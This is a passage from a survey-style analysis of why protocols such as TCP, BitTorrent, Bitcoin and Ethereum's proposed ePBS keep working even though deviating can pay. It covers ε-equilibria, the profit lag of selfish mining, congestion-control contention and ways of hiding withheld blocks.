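The proposer commits before seeing the builder's profitable trades, so it cannot copy them. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), this leaves only the builder to hold accountable, and builders must post a deposit.

The objection concerns the delay between the first two steps. Suppose a builder bids 0.05 coins for a block whose trades should earn 0.08. Within seconds, prices move and the trades would lose 0.20. Revealing the contents would now cost the builder 0.25, while withholding them would cost only the bid of 0.05. The builder withholds them, and users' transactions wait for another slot. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025) notes that a builder can do this alone, whereas under the present system it would need a relay's help. If builders have eight seconds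 to decide, an estimated average of under 1 percent of blocks would be worth withholding, based on past blocks, and up to 6 percent on volatile days. A shorter delay or a penalty for withholding would reduce the risk.

EIP-7732 is not yet in force. It is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which developers first planned to activate on Hoodi, a public test network, on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), they have postponed the Hoodi activation to 15 December and have not set a date for the main network.

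A later comparison will face the same difficulty as the earlier ones, because the upgrade makes other changes too. Chowdhary reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (2026) that it changes the gas charged for various operations, and mentions in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026) a rise in the gas limit to 200 million. Larger blocks take longer to spread and may arrive late without anyone withholding them. If more slots lack transactions after the upgrade, researchers will have to check whether the failures cluster in moments of sharp price movement, when withholding is profitable.

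## Why some protocols that are not equilibria keep working

Participants can gain by deviating from TCP, BitTorrent and Bitcoin, yet all three have kept working for years. Under SACK, a version of TCP that recovers well from losses, a sender does best by turning off congestion control. Christin and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that SACK and a similar version already carried most Internet traffic, and that no collapse had followed. If the theory is wrong about such a case, its warnings about other protocols may deserve little weight. How much weight they deserve depends on why the deviation did not spread, because some of the possible reasons would disappear if the stakes grew or if somebody offered the deviation as a free download.

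### Gains too small to chase

Christin and colleagues suggested that participants settle for a nearly optimal choice. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by changing only their own behaviour, so a Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0. A larger ε can represent the effort of finding a better choice and modifying the software to make it.

In one computer security game, users decide how much to spend on protection. An attacker breaks into the machines with the lowest level, which costs each owner a fixed amount P, and everyone else pays only what they spent. In the only pure Nash equilibrium everyone spends P, but real computers differ widely in their security. Christin and colleagues constructed an ε-equilibrium, with ε = P/4, in which users pick levels at random between 0 and P. If P is 100, a user who spends nothing is certain to be a victim and loses 100. One who spends 50 is a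 victim half the time and loses 75 on average, the lowest possible, so nobody can gain more than 25 by switching. But a quarter of the cost of a break-in is a large gain to ignore, and Christin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be wrong.

For TCP, Christin and colleagues assumed that n senders each add one packet to their windows per round trip and that one of them may add up to K more. That sender then gains at most K/n of the link's capacity. With 1,000 senders and K = 1, the gain is at most a thousandth of the capacity, but the sender had only a thousandth to begin with, so its speed nearly doubles. The bound on the gain, ε, would have to be about as large as the whole link if there were no limit K. The paper justifies the limit by supposing that senders experiment in small steps, but a sender who gains from one step has a reason to take another.

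In the last example, n computers choose which links to maintain. A link costs m, and each step along a route costs l. If m is below l/n, the only pure equilibrium links every computer to every other. If m is above l/n, a star, in which all links lead to one central computer, is an equilibrium. Real networks have more varied shapes, and Christin and colleagues argue that any network is an ε-equilibrium when m is within ε of l/n. This cannot be true of every network. In a long chain, a computer at one end can shorten half its routes by adding a link to the middle, which can lower its costs by far more than ε if relaying costs little.

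Near-rationality is most convincing as an explanation when the gain from deviating is small compared with what a participant already has. It does not explain why BitTorrent users kept their standard clients, since BitTyrant's median gain was 70 percent. It also weakens as the stakes grow. With 35 percent of Bitcoin's hash rate and γ = 0, selfish mining eventually raises a miner's income by about 5 percent. Bahrani and colleagues put the fixed reward for one block at over $300,000 in February 2025, so for such a miner 5 percent was worth about $700,000 a day.

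### Weeks of losses before any profit

A selfish miner earns less than before until the difficulty falls, and then needs time to recover the loss. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, calculated how long this takes on Bitcoin. Once the first, slower difficulty period ends, their formula for the remaining wait, in periods of two weeks, simplifies to

(1 − γ)(1 − 2α) / [γ(1 − 2α) − (1 − 3α)].

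The denominator measures how far the miner is above Eyal and Sirer's threshold, so the wait grows without limit as a miner's share approaches the threshold. Including the first period, the total times are:

| Hash-rate share α | Weeks to break even, γ = 0 | Weeks to break even, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Never | 26.5 |
| 0.30 | Never | 6.5 |
| 0.34 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.35 | 14.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

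With a share of 0.35 and γ = 0, the miner earns about 740 blocks in the first period instead of 940. The shortfall is worth about $60 million at the February 2025 value, and the miner recovers only 33 blocks of it every two weeks. The calculation assumes that no new miners arrive, although an easier puzzle would attract them.

Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh (2026), in *When Does Being Selfish Pay Off?*, put the usual wait for the original strategy at tens of weeks. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, found a wait of under eight weeks for a wide range of parameters. Both can be right because the wait depends on how far the miner is above the threshold, as the table shows.

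More profitable strategies can take longer to pay off. Doger and Ulukus found that strategies close to the optimum orphan more blocks in the first period, which deepens the initial loss. For a miner with a tenth of the hash rate and γ = 0.9, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculated a wait of ten weeks for selfish mining and more than six months before alternating between selfish and ordinary mining stays ahead for good. A miner with little cash may not survive that long. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) accounts for the risk of bankruptcy and finds that over about two weeks a miner earns more by following the protocol.

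Grunspan and Pérez-Marco believe that nobody has carried out selfish mining on Bitcoin because it loses money for weeks before it becomes profitable. Two deviations that did occur fit this explanation, since neither required weeks of losses. Miners switched between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash in 2017, and F2Pool falsified timestamps on Ethereum. But Qubic kept withholding blocks while losing money, so such losses do not deter a miner with aims other than profit.

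Some attacks on mining pools also avoid the wait for a profit. The attacker joins a pool and submits partial solutions, which earn a share of the pool's income, but keeps any full solution secret. If someone outside the pool finds a block, the attacker releases the hidden solution to compete with it. The attacker also shifts computing power between the pool and its own mining. Doger and Ulukus found that such an attacker often gains from the start, especially against a small pool.

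Changes in how miners earn their income could also make selfish mining profitable sooner. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) shows that when fees vary greatly from block to block, selfish mining can be profitable even before the difficulty changes. Finkbeiner and colleagues found that a deviator can profit up to 15 times sooner by offering fees to miners who extend its branch. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of selfish mining, estimates that the original strategy needs only 26.5 percent of the hash rate, rather than 33 percent, if a quarter of miners favour the branch that promises them more income but otherwise follow the rules.

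### Senders that rarely compete

TCP may have survived partly because most senders do not compete with one another. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, propose that competition between congestion control algorithms seldom determines how much bandwidth a transfer gets. Two transfers compete only if they share a link, that link is the bottleneck, and their packets wait in the same queue. Brown and colleagues give several reasons why this is uncommon:

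- Internet providers sell plans with different speeds and hold customers to the speed they bought. They also upgrade the links between networks, often keeping them below 60 to 70 percent full.
- Large companies carry much of their traffic on private networks, where one owner can divide the capacity.
- Most transfers are so short that they end before congestion control has much effect.
- Most traffic is video, which needs only a limited speed. Even game streaming uses no more than 20 to 30 million bits per second.

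A link can still become overloaded without such competition. In the 2014 dispute between Netflix and the internet provider Comcast, total demand overloaded the links, and the companies solved the problem by adding capacity.

Brown and colleagues examined 9,894 connection tests that users ran in June 2023 through M-Lab, a public measurement project. They excluded 5,761 tests with too few data points, 4,008 in which the application or the receiver limited the speed, and 90 that seemed to use mobile networks. Most of the remaining 35 had a fairly steady speed.

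This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because more than half the tests had too little data and a test counted as limited even if the limit applied only briefly. Brown and colleagues point out that such records cannot show what a more aggressive sender would have achieved, and they propose measuring this directly with an algorithm that detects whether other traffic reacts to it. Competition can still occur within one household, as when an advertisement slowed Apple's video stream in the 2023 survey of websites. Brown and colleagues also leave open what happens on very slow connections, which are most common in rural areas and developing countries.

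Where providers separate their customers' traffic, the protection should last. Whatever software an aggressive sender uses, it can take capacity only from the same customer's other traffic, much as under fair queueing. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep traffic separate, because customers who want more speed have to buy a more expensive plan.

### Costs that limit the damage

Where senders do compete, the drain on their own resources may limit the waste. Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, studied users who open several TCP connections at once, as download accelerators such as FlashGet do. A user who cares only about goodput always gains by opening another connection. The link stays full, but the loss rate approaches 100 percent as the number of connections grows. Zhang and colleagues measure waste as the number of packets sent per packet delivered, relative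 to the number when everyone opens one connection. This ratio, the price of anarchy, has no upper bound if connections are unlimited.

The result changes if each packet sent lowers a user's payoff by a fraction β of what a delivered packet adds. Sending then benefits the user only if more than a fraction β of the packets arrive, so at equilibrium the loss rate stays below 1 − β and the price of anarchy below 1/β. If β is 0.2, users send fewer than five packets for each one delivered. Zhang and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium when all users have the same round-trip time, and that users return to it after a small disturbance.

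They offer this as a partial explanation for why no collapse occurred, but the evidence is a model and simulations, not measurements of users' costs. The bound is also weak when the sending cost β is low. At β = 0.01, it allows almost 100 packets for each one delivered. Costs do not make the outcome fair either. When Zhang and colleagues added the cost of keeping connections open, users with more powerful computers got a larger share of the link.

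### Owners who would lose from a visible attack

Miners own machines and coins that would lose value if an attack damaged confidence in the currency. With γ = 0, a 4.5 percent fall in the currency's price would cancel the gain from selfish mining for a miner with 35 percent of the hash rate, and a 17 percent fall would cancel it for one with 40 percent.

In *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, Bahrani and Weinberg consider this perhaps the strongest reason miners might refrain from selfish mining. They also point out that a public pool has to tell its members to withhold blocks, so members would notice and could leave. A large private miner doesn't face that risk because it has no pool members.

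There is little evidence that markets punish such attacks. Monero's price fell only 1 percent during Qubic's campaign. Bahrani and Weinberg could not tell whether the discovery of F2Pool's false timestamps had hurt the pool or the price of ether.

They also showed how a deviator could avoid detection. Ordinary selfish mining leaves runs of contested positions in the chain, where two blocks compete, while in their model of slow connections such positions occur independently. To imitate slow connections, the deviator chooses at random whether to let a secret block compete with a rival's, unless it needs the block to win a race already under way. It weights the choice so that every position has the same probability β of being contested. If the block is not chosen to compete, the deviator publishes it early, which orphans nothing and gives up some profit.

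If the deviator wins a fraction δ of the contests, its share of the chain is

α + (δ + α − 1)β,

so it gains when δ is greater than 1 − α. When contests are rare and the deviator loses every tie, it loses a contest only if the other miners find the next two blocks, which has probability (1 − α)². The condition for a profit becomes (1 − α)² < α, which gives the strategy's threshold of 38.2 percent.

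The formula also limits a hidden deviator's gain in income to the fraction β, even if it wins every contest. If one position in 60 were contested, about the rate of accidental splits when Eyal and Sirer wrote, the gain would be at most 1.7 percent. A higher β would increase the gain but make the network appear to be slowing down. Hiding therefore removes much of both the risk and the profit. The proof covers only the pattern of blocks. Bahrani and Weinberg expect that timestamps would be hard to fake convincingly, and Qubic's blocks did stand out by their timestamps and late arrival.

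### When deviating becomes a download

Many people never change the software they are given. Akella and colleagues suggested this as a reason TCP users had kept congestion control on, and it may also explain why BitTyrant did not displace standard clients.

The protection that inertia gives a protocol can disappear quickly. Opening ten connections at once used to require some skill, but with a program like FlashGet it takes one click. Inertia also matters less where companies choose the software, since one decision at a hosting company can change the congestion control of thousands of websites.

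Deviating is becoming easier for miners too. Bahrani and Weinberg note that miners may have had more urgent engineering work than selfish mining, but expect this to matter less as the industry matures. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested two programs that choose a mining strategy after each difficulty adjustment, one with fixed rules and one based on a language model. Both reliably found the most profitable strategy at low cost.

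Software that makes deviating easier removes the protection that comes from inertia, but it does not change what a deviator earns behind a router that separates traffic or what the deviator pays to send a packet. Near-rationality and the fear of long-term losses are also temporary protections, because they depend on the size of the gain from deviating and on how miners are paid.
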